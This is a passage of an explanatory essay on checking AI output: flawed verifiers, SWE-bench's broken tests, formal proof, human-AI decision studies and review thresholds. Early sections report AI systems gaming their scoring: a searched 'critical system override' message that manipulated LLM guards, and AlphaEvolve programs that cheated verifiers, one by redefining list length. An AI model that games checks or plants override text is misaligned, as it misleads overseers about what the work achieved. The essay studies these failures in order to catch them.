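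In one logic puzzle, automatic scoring favored an answer that broke the rules over a correct one. Cheap language models played three guards, and a correct strategy should have guaranteed a prize of $110. It earned only $83 on average because the models could not reliably answer its convoluted questions. The search then found a message that announced a "critical system override" and told the guards to answer truthfully, which earned the full $110.

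A verifier can also be accurate but test too few cases. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the instructions were to find a method that worked on square grids of every size, but the verifier tested only grids whose side length was a perfect square. The search found methods that were optimal on those grids, but the one that the researchers tested on other sizes performed inconsistently there. As with the robots' reward functions, the score determined the result, even where it differed from the instructions.

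### What expert advice adds

Georgiev and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve "has always performed much better" for experts in the problem's subject than for other users, and that insightful advice in the prompt almost always led to significantly better results. They base both claims on their own experience rather than a controlled comparison of users, and experts may also have written better verifiers or put in more time.

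For a few problems, they describe runs with and without a particular piece of advice.

| Problem | Without the advice | Advice | With the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference bases (lower is better) | No improvement on the record of 2.6571 | Code for a known construction | 2.6390 |
| Balanced sequences (longer is better) | 200 terms | Try sequences that are at least roughly multiplicative | 380 terms |
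| Nikodym sets (more points left out is better) | About q log q points left out | A set that leaves out about q^(3/2) points exists | About q^(3/2) points left out |

A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n, and its score is the square of the set's size divided by n. A balanced sequence consists of +1s and −1s, and the running total of every second term, every third term and so on from the start must stay between −2 and 2. A Nikodym set here is part of a finite plane of q² points, chosen so that every point in the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set.

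The advice about Nikodym sets described how good a result was possible, without giving a method for reaching it. Ignoring constant factors, that result leaves out about a million points for q = 10,201, instead of about 94,000. In this case and the first, the advice came from published mathematics, so the supervisor supplied part of a known answer. The comparisons also use few runs, and the search depends on chance.

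Advice can also hold a search back. On one classical inequality, the best possible constant is about 1.5675. While AlphaEvolve was looking for a general pattern, the researchers gave it hints based on an earlier construction. Its results improved from 1.5 to about 1.533, but the solutions were essentially variations on the hints. Advice in the prompt acts as a prior, and nothing in the system reduces its influence as results come in.

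In another case, the search led the experts to discover their own mistake. They believed they had a complete description of which pairs of numbers satisfied a certain inequality about polynomials, and they used AlphaEvolve to try to confirm this by ruling out all other pairs. It could not rule out some pairs just outside the region they had described. The researchers realised that they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions, that the polynomial's roots add up to zero. They conjectured two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

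### Revising the aim during the search

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians from universities in the US and Europe who used AlphaEvolve for three months. They ran more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each, on problems they chose themselves, and published several papers on their findings.

Most participants started with a rough description and had an AI assistant draft the starting program and the verifier. They ran a quick test, corrected the draft and tested it again. One participant, whom the researchers consider representative, ran a series of short experiments on a problem, changing the set-up each time, before starting any that lasted several days. The researchers call this process of working out a goal by running experiments "intentmaking".

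For example, one participant wanted to cut a set of edges with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in higher dimensions) as possible. The score was the number of hyperplanes, so it did not change as the search got closer to eliminating one. Giving credit for cutting most of the edges would have helped, but the participant pointed out to the development team that cutting 99% of the edges is very different from cutting all of them. The team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete arrangements while complete ones still scored better.

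Participants also had to change verifiers that the search had exploited. One said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". AlphaEvolve cannot edit the verifier, but one program got around it by creating a new type of list with its own definition of length. Another AI assistant checked for common loopholes before each experiment, and Bäuerle and colleagues say it caught many, but new ones still often appeared during the search.

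The mathematicians corrected these objectives by examining what had earned the high scores. They seldom read the programs, which could exceed 1,000 lines, and instead looked at the objects the programs produced and pictures of them. Some let an experiment run longer to find out whether a good result was a lucky configuration or a new strategy.

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the revisions improved the results. All the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and the participants faced no strict limits on computing. People who had to pay for each run might revise their aims less often, or think longer before the first run.

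### Tests and maintainers

Programmers check code automatically by running tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, uses tests to check models' fixes for 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the project's code, and must fix the problem without seeing the tests. The fix counts as correct if it passes tests that check whether the problem is solved and whether the rest of the program still works.

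In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for no longer reporting scores on it. The first was that many tests rejected correct solutions. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description.
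- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single fault, but the tests came from a change that had repaired three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which were selected because they were hard for o3. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all 82 and solved the rest would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

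The second reason was that models had been trained on some of the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from the project's history. The two faults reinforce each other, because a model trained on the original solution is more likely to supply the unstated details that a narrow test requires. A higher score may therefore reflect more memorized solutions rather than better programming.

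Three experts had already examined each of 1,699 problems to screen out bad tests and select the 500. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement benchmark, but later estimated in an audit that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

When tests pass some incorrect changes and fail some correct ones, the errors can cancel out in a benchmark's average without making the tests safer to rely on. Suppose 60 of 100 proposed changes are correct, and the tests pass 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the incorrect ones. Then 54 correct changes and eight incorrect ones pass. The score of 62% is close to the true 60%, but a project that accepted only the changes that passed would take on eight incorrect ones and lose six correct ones.

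A maintainer, the person responsible for a software project, decides whether to merge a change, or accept it into the shared code. A change that works may still be hard to read, repeat existing code or alter something nobody asked about. Benchmarks can also use human judgement instead of tests. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

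OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified does not show how many code changes pass their tests but would not satisfy a maintainer. Measuring this would require both running the tests and having maintainers review the same changes. Maintainers can disagree or miss defects, and any automatic grader that imitates them is another proxy. But judging changes by whether a maintainer would merge them does penalise faults that the tests don't check for.

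### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover infinitely many inputs, whereas a test tries only particular ones. The author writes both the theorem and the proof in a precise language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. The program rejects an invalid argument, however persuasive it is and however many candidates the search has tried. This removes most of the loopholes described above, as long as the checking program is sound.

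Georgiev and colleagues used Lean for one of AlphaEvolve's results, a family of Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a construction that worked well for many prime numbers. A second AI system, Deep Think, derived a formula for the size of the sets and a proof in ordinary mathematical language, and the researchers compared the formula with the sizes they had computed. A third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. For a four-dimensional version, the argument was too hard for AlphaProof in 2025 and there was no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, so the researchers checked the proof by hand.

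Programmers can also prove properties of software, though this has traditionally been slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. If the code violates a property, no valid proof of that property exists, so trying to prove it can expose the fault.

Suppose someone proves that single-threaded test programs built from a certain library cannot crash with a memory error on any input of up to 16 bytes. There are more than 10³⁸ such inputs, far too many to test, but the proof covers all of them, including any that an attacker might search for.

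The statement also covers only single-threaded test programs, so it doesn't rule out faults that arise when several parts of a program run at once, or faults in other software that uses the library differently. Larger inputs could still cause a crash, and a program with no memory errors can still return the wrong answer. In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) argues that passing a test or proof check shows only that a candidate meets the stated constraints.

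The supervisor therefore no longer has to follow every step of the proof, but does have to make sure that the theorem describes the intended task. For a program, the theorem says that the code meets its specification, a precise statement of what the code must do. Consider a program f that should sort any list x. A first specification might be:

f(x) is in ascending order, for every list x

Suppose the specification for a sorting program f requires only that the output f(x) be in order for every input list x. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker would rightly accept a proof that it does. The specification also needs to require that f(x) contain exactly the same items as x, each the same number of times. Even then, it sets no limit on how long the sorting may take.

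Real specifications can have less obvious gaps. The billing program that ignored refunds, in the experiment on silent defects, could have come with a valid proof that it added up every charge correctly. If a machine also writes the specification, the supervisor has to read it especially carefully, because a search rewarded for finished proofs may favour properties that are easy to prove. The supervisor can test a specification by writing a few deliberately wrong programs and checking whether it rules them out. For example, the program that returns an empty list would expose the gap in the first sorting specification.

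## When does a human final decision improve on the machine's?

Some judgements can't be checked automatically when they are made, such as whether a defendant will return to court or what diagnosis fits an X-ray. In these cases, organisations often give a machine's recommendation to a person, who makes the final decision. If accuracy is the only concern, this is worthwhile only when it produces synergy, meaning that the person and machine together are more accurate than either alone. Otherwise the organisation could use whichever of the two is better.

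Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the results as 370 effect sizes, using a measure called Hedges' g:

g = (average of the combination − average of the better one alone) / standard deviation

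The effect size g includes a small correction for sample size. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means the human-machine combination scored 2.3 points below the better of the two alone.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – tasks of deciding between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
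| – tasks of creating something open-ended | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – people stronger than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – AI stronger than the people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |

The AI therefore helped people a good deal, but on average a person and an AI together still did worse than the better of the two alone. Where the law or safety rules out full automation, comparing the pair with people alone may be more useful.

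Publication bias probably doesn't explain the loss, because journals would be more likely to favour studies that found gains. The choice of baseline may explain a little of it. When a person and an AI are about equally good, luck partly determines which scores higher in an experiment, and the combination is then compared with the luckier one. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

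### Deciding, creating and relative strength

Only 34 of the effect sizes came from creative tasks, too few to establish a gain, although the difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, since a person can supply the idea for a picture or a report while the machine fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between them. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. Their average g was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so it remains unclear whether dividing the task this way helps.

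Whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone made a larger difference. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People sorting pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have been more accurate if they had always accepted its answer.

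If the people's mistakes on the reviews were independent of the AI's, a rough calculation suggests that the two would disagree on about 48% of reviews and that the AI would be right in 69% of those disagreements. If people changed their minds only when they disagreed with the AI, they must have picked the right side in about 60% of disagreements to reach an overall accuracy of 69%, so they would have done better by always siding with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust themselves.

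A later experiment, reported in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), fits this pattern. Its 233 participants checked facts with the help of an AI that was right 70% of the time, and they were right 66% of the time on average. If the pattern holds, human final decisions will lower accuracy on more tasks as AI improves. The experiments in the meta-analysis used systems from 2023 or earlier, so this may already be true of some tasks at which people then outperformed the AI.

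### Learning from outcomes

People can work out when to trust a machine only if they find out whether they or the machine was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

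The average g was 0.12 with feedback (95% interval −0.28 to 0.34) and −0.17 without it (−0.37 to 0.00). The evidence for a difference was weak, with a Bayes factor of 2.4. The data were only 2.4 times as likely under a model in which feedback mattered as under one in which it did not.

The difference was clearer in experiments where the AI explained its recommendations. The average g in these was 0.30 with feedback (−0.18 to 0.48) and −0.31 without it (−0.48 to −0.11), with a Bayes factor of 21. Vaccaro and colleagues had found no overall effect of explanations. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that this overall finding may combine two opposite effects, since an explanation can help people who can test it against results and mislead people who can't. However, only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, compared with 148 from conditions with explanations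 alone.

None of the 74 studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so these comparisons are between different studies. Researchers may find it easiest to give feedback on tasks with clear answers, and those tasks may suit collaboration for other reasons. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time accounting for one other characteristic from the original meta-analysis, and the results kept the same direction. That makes some alternative explanations less likely but can't rule out differences that nobody recorded. Berger and colleagues call the results correlational and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

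In three studies with trial-by-trial data, participants learned to side with a better AI only when they had informative signals. This is more direct evidence of learning, but someone who learns to follow a stronger AI can at most match it. Synergy requires the person to recognise which cases the AI gets wrong.

### Two readings of the same X-ray

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how 227 radiologists combined an AI's predictions with their own judgement. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and estimated the probability that each of several conditions was present. The experiment varied whether they saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as symptoms and laboratory results. The AI had learned from X-rays alone. Five experienced chest specialists, who saw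 both the X-rays and the histories, supplied the reference answers.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. They failed to produce a better result with the AI even though they had useful information that it lacked, the clinical history, which reduced the average error by 4%.

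Agarwal and colleagues explain the failure with a model of how people update a belief:

log(final odds) = b · log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d · log(own odds)

The likelihood ratio is how much more often the AI makes a given prediction for patients with the condition than for patients without it. Someone who combined independent evidence correctly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's prediction (b) and their own opinion (d). The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight relative to their own opinion.

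Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction favours the condition by 10 to 1. If the two judgements rest on separate evidence, the correct odds are 10 to 4, a probability of 71%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist reaches only 35%.

Underweighting alone cannot explain why the AI sometimes made the radiologists' decisions worse. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a person whose only mistake is to underweight good advice still gains from it, because every change of mind is in the right direction. In the model that best fitted the data, the radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen, although both came from the same X-ray.

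In the example, the AI may have reacted to the same faint shadow that led the radiologist to say 20%. If its prediction adds nothing new, the correct answer is still 20%, and moving to 35% counts the shadow twice. The move to 35% can therefore be too small or too large, depending on how much the two readings overlap, which the radiologist can't tell from the AI's number.

Double counting can move a belief in the wrong direction. The model predicted this in 22.5% of the radiologists' assessments, and in those cases the AI increased their average error. The AI reduced the error in the 25.1% of assessments where the model predicted a clear benefit. In the rest, where the model made no firm prediction, the error rose slightly. The gains and losses almost exactly cancelled out. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure.

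The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its judgements and theirs would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Because the radiologists fell well short of that ideal, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Alex Moehring has also suggested that a slightly weaker AI can sometimes help a person more if it learns from information the person doesn't already have.

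The AI was an image classifier from 2019, and the radiologists used it only during the experiment. The specialists' shared opinion, which defined the correct answer, may also be wrong in some cases, but Agarwal and colleagues found similar results with several other definitions.

### Child-welfare workers with faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a natural test of whether people can correct a machine when they have information of their own. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. Staff later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs, often recording a zero where a family had a history with public services.

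*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares recalculated scores with the ones the workers had seen. Among cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Among investigated cases, more than half of those with scores that were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

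Workers also overrode some scores that were too high. The tool marked the cases with the highest risk scores for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. Workers investigated 66% of all marked cases, but only 57% of those that a correct calculation would not have marked.

The workers could correct for the fault without discovering it. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, which still held the correct information. So they had some evidence that the tool didn't, unlike a radiologist who looks at the same image as an AI. De-Arteaga and colleagues also think it helped that the workers had learned to judge cases before the tool existed. People who start the job with the tool may not develop the same skill.

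The study compares decisions with a corrected score, which is only a prediction. Most of the errors were small, and some cases with inflated scores may still have deserved a visit. The results show that the workers did not follow the scores blindly, but not that the workers and the tool together did better than a correctly working tool would have done alone.

### Judges who override a risk score

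*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares judges' decisions with an algorithm's in a large US city. The judges decided whether to release defendants before trial. The algorithm predicted the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges could overrule it.

A judge who releases more people will normally see more misconduct, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. Cases reached the judges more or less at random, so the researchers could base this estimate on similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

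Judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. The remaining 10% outperformed the algorithm.

All the judges had information that the algorithm lacked, so access alone does not explain the difference between the better and weaker judges. Both groups treated the information in the algorithm's records in much the same way. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

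Judges get poor feedback on their decisions, which makes it hard for them to improve. They may find out that someone they released committed a crime, but they never find out whether someone they detained would have caused no trouble.

Recommendations can also change judges' decisions without giving them new information. The economist Alex Albright compared bail cases with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation for leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions behind them stayed the same. Albright attributes this to judges facing less blame for a mistake, because they can point to the recommendation if a released defendant offends. A judge may therefore agree with the machine to avoid blame, rather than because they believe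 it is right.

### Managers who override prices and stock decisions

Retailers can test overrides more directly by blocking some of them at random. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha studied a car parts seller whose merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but they increased it for products whose sales were still growing. The losses came from mature and declining products. A plausible reason is that a new part has little sales history for a tool to learn from, so a merchant's knowledge of the market is more useful.

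*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two much larger experiments run by the fashion retailer Zalando. An algorithm sets the discount on each product, and managers who specialise in a category, such as men's outdoor clothing, can replace it with a larger one. The managers follow trends that are hard to turn into data, but they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm can vary it.

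The first experiment, on 32,000 products, blocked only the overrides that the company expected to do badly, based on predicted profit margins. Blocking them raised profits. The second, on 650,000 products, blocked every override. Revenue fell, and profits did not change significantly. The overrides that the company expected to do well had raised profits.

So the managers had valuable knowledge, but they also made changes that wasted it. Zalando could predict, before overrides took effect, which ones were likely to help. This suggests that a company can keep many of the good overrides and block many of the bad ones. Three of the four authors worked at Zalando.

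Few field studies can establish which was right when a person and a machine disagree. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. Some still rejected about half, while others accepted nearly all.

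The fall could mean that radiologists had learned how reliable the AI was, or that they had stopped checking it as carefully. Patient mortality did not change, even though each radiologist handled nearly twice as many scans a month. That is reassuring about the system as a whole, but we can't tell from mortality alone whether the radiologists' remaining objections were correct.

### Limiting the harm that advice can do

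Advice can harm a person's decision by talking them out of a right answer, and it can fail to help by leaving a wrong answer uncorrected. Suppose a person would be right alone with probability p. After seeing the machine's advice, they abandon a right answer with probability h and replace a wrong one with the right one with probability r. Their final accuracy is

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r

With p = 80%, h = 5% and r = 30%, the final decision is right 82% of the time. That improves on the person's initial 80%, but a machine that is right 85% of the time would do better alone. Measuring h and r requires a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. The seven clinical studies examined in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) all recorded this by asking clinicians for a diagnosis first.

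Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, introduce a method that controls the machine's side of both problems. In each round of a conversation, the person names a set of possible answers, H, and the AI replies with its own set, C. The user chooses limits for two kinds of error:

- Counterfactual harm, when the right answer is in H but the AI leaves it out of C.
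- A complementarity failure, when the right answer is missing from H and the AI fails to supply it.

Users can define when each error counts. In the experiments, harm counted in any round, but a complementarity failure counted only in the last one.

The AI gives each possible answer a score, which is high when it considers the answer unlikely. It includes an answer that the person has already named if the score is no more than a threshold τ, and any other answer if the score is no more than a threshold λ. Once the truth is known, the program adjusts τ:

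new τ = max{0, τ + η(E − ε)}

E is 1 if harm occurred and 0 otherwise, ε is the error rate the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. The method adjusts λ in the same way, using complementarity failures instead of harm and δ instead of ε as the limit.

Suppose ε is 5% and η is 0.05. Each harmful omission raises the threshold τ by 0.0475, which makes the AI less likely to drop the person's answers. Each case without a harmful omission lowers τ by 0.0025. It takes 19 such cases to cancel one harmful omission, so τ settles where about one case in 20 has one.

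Noorani and colleagues prove that after T cases the average rate of harm is at most

ε + (1 + η)/(ηT)

With the same settings, the ceiling falls from 26% after 100 cases to 7.1% after 1,000. The proof makes no assumptions about how people behave or how good the AI is, so it still holds if people become more trusting or the problems get harder.

The rate covers all cases, including those where the person was wrong from the start. If people start with the right answer only half the time, a 5% limit allows the AI to drop it in 10% of the cases where they had it. The guarantee also doesn't limit the size of the AI's sets, so an AI that listed every possible answer would never make either error. And someone has to supply the correct answer after each case, which a hospital or court often can't do.

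The guarantee applies to the AI's sets, not to what people decide, so Noorani and colleagues ran an experiment with 50 online participants to test how the sets relate to people's decisions. Each participant saw a cluttered picture for one second and gave a range of three numbers for how many shapes of a certain kind it contained. An AI that had analysed a noisy version of the picture then suggested a set of answers, and the participant could revise the range. Each participant did 20 pictures with one of three versions of the method.

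In the version that allowed 5% harm, people whose range had included the right answer abandoned it 5.1% of the time when the AI kept it in its set and 35.3% when the AI left it out. In the version that allowed 30%, people who had missed the right answer then found it 35.8% of the time when the AI supplied it and 6.4% when it didn't. Hard pictures may have misled both the people and the AI, which would exaggerate these gaps. Comparing the versions avoids that problem because participants were randomly assigned to them. People gave up right answers more often with the version that allowed more harm, and recovered from wrong ones more often when the limit on complementarity failures was stricter.

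### A legal duty to oversee

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many systems used in hiring, credit, policing and medicine. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

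The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date of these duties for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for most systems, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

In 2022, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because they let an agency justify a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it, and that person may take the blame when it fails.

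The judges' record supports Green's first claim better than the child-welfare workers' record does. Both groups could overrule the machine, which is much of what Article 14 requires. The article does not require anyone to show that overseers have separate evidence, learn how their decisions turn out, or improve on the system's accuracy.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case. Some of that evidence may be hard to get in advance. Angelova and colleagues' comparison, for example, relied on several years of decisions that judges had already made with the algorithm in use.

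## Where should limited human attention go?

A law can require people to oversee a machine, but it can't give them time to check everything the machine produces. They have to choose, and the basic rule is to check an output when

(chance of an error) × (chance that the check corrects it) × (loss avoided) > cost of the check

Suppose 2% of the invoices a machine processes contain an error, a reviewer finds and corrects 60% of those errors, and each error that gets through costs $5,000. Checking an invoice then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $60, so it is worth doing if it costs less. If an error costs only $50, the same check saves an average of 60 cents.

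*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a version of the rule for software that reads financial documents. A figure has a probability q of being correct, an error costs L, a check costs c, and r is the probability that the figure is wrong after the check. Accepting the figure unchecked has an expected loss of (1 − q)L. Checking it has an expected loss of c + rL, so checking pays if

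q < 1 − r − c/L

The term r includes errors the reviewer introduces. If the invoice reviewer introduces errors into 0.5% of the correct invoices, and each error costs the same $5,000, the value of a check falls from $60 to $35.50.

Poor estimates of error rates lead reviewers to check the wrong items. Suppose a company has 500 invoices from old suppliers, with a 1% error rate, and 500 from new suppliers, with a 4% error rate, and can check only 500 in total. Checking the new suppliers' invoices corrects 12 errors on average and saves $60,000. If the company wrongly believes that the old suppliers' invoices are riskier and checks those instead, the same amount of work corrects 3 errors on average and saves $15,000.

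Showing that an error rate is low takes many checks. If n independent checks find no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. A company needs 149 clean results to show that the rate is below 2%, and about 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. These figures assume that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer misses 40% of errors, the company needs about 250 clean results, rather than 149, to show that the rate is below 2%.

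A reviewer does not have to check the whole output. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts written by AI. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours lost. Checking a whole draft took nine lookups, so a full check saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error. When the prompt included the true error rate, the reviewer almost always checked either nothing or everything, and it switched from one to the other near that 4.5% threshold.

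That wasted some cheap opportunities. On faulty drafts, the reviewer caught 32% of errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. A single lookup therefore saves an average of 192 minutes per faulty draft, and is worth making at any error rate above about 1.6%. (The detection rates come from only 25 drafts each.)

### Releasing some answers and reviewing the rest

Checking everything can still be worthwhile for tasks such as copying figures from a form, where a check takes much less time than the task itself. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that it isn't worthwhile for work that depends on judgement, where checking an answer takes nearly as long as reaching one. To save time on such work, an organisation has to release some answers unchecked.

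*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proposes a rule for choosing which tasks to send to a human expert. The rule applies to systems in which one AI model answers a question and a second scores the answer and gives feedback so that the first can try again. It has two settings, the score an answer must reach and the number of attempts allowed. The system releases the first answer that reaches the required score. If none does within the allowed attempts, an expert takes the task.

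To choose the settings, the organisation first runs the system on pilot tasks, each with a randomly chosen threshold, and experts judge the answers that meet it. For each combination of settings, a statistical test calculates how likely it would be to see as few errors as the experts found if the true error rate were at the organisation's limit. The method approves the combinations that pass this test, after correcting for the number of tests, and uses the approved one that releases the most answers. If no combination passes, experts do all the work.

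With a limit of 5% and a confidence level of 90%, the method has at most a 10% chance of choosing a rule whose true error rate exceeds 5%. This holds no matter how unreliable the AI's scores are, as long as later tasks resemble the pilot tasks. With three thresholds and up to ten attempts, a rule that allows all ten attempts passes if experts check 88 of its answers and find no errors.

Cho and Sun tested the method on questions about financial reports, using corrected benchmark answers in place of experts' judgements. The table compares their method with trusting repeated high scores.

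| How the system chose answers to release | Share of questions answered without an expert | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and Sun's method, 1,000 judgements | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Cho and Sun's method, 5,000 judgements | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.95 | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| Three perfect scores in a row | 1.3% | 0% |

The AI system was the same in every row. With 1,000 judgements, the method sent every question to experts in 27 of 30 repeats, because it had too little evidence to approve anything. With 5,000, it approved releasing the first answer that got a perfect score in 29 of 30 repeats. If judging an answer takes as long as answering the question, the organisation recovers the time spent on those 5,000 judgements after roughly 20,000 further questions.

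The number of judgements needed rises steeply as the true error rate approaches the limit. In a simulation, the method needed 600 judgements when the gap was five percentage points and 16,300 when it was one. On a set of harder financial questions, the perfect-score rule had an error rate of about 1.5%, but 800 judgements were never enough to approve it under a 5% limit.

Raising the threshold never releases more answers, but it can increase the share that are wrong. Cho and Sun prove this with three tasks. The AI makes three attempts at each task, and only the second is wrong. The attempts score 1/3, 2/3 and 1 on task A, 0, 2/3 and 1 on task B, and 0, 0 and 1 on task C.

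| Threshold | Task A | Task B | Task C | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | First answer, right | Second answer, wrong | Third answer, right | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | Second answer, wrong | Second answer, wrong | Third answer, right | 2/3 |
| 3/4 | Third answer, right | Third answer, right | Third answer, right | 0 |

On task A, the middle threshold rejects a correct first answer and releases a wrong second one. Raising the threshold can also increase the error rate when the AI makes only one attempt. Suppose 50 answers score above 0.80 and five of them are wrong. If ten of the 50 score above 0.95 and two of those are wrong, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 increases the error rate from 10% to 20%. An organisation therefore has to measure the error rate at each threshold it might use.

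### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

Two AI systems can make the same number of mistakes but differ in how well their confidence indicates which answers are wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference can reduce human review. The researchers, mostly from Scale AI, gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a confidence level with every answer, and answers with confidence below a threshold went to human review.

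If a share k of answers skips review, a fraction a of those are right, and reviewers get a fraction h of the others right, the overall reliability is

R = k · a + (1 − k) · h

Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold on half the questions and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if they could establish with 95% confidence that its reliability was at least 76%. The table compares two systems whose accuracy without review differed by 0.3 percentage points.

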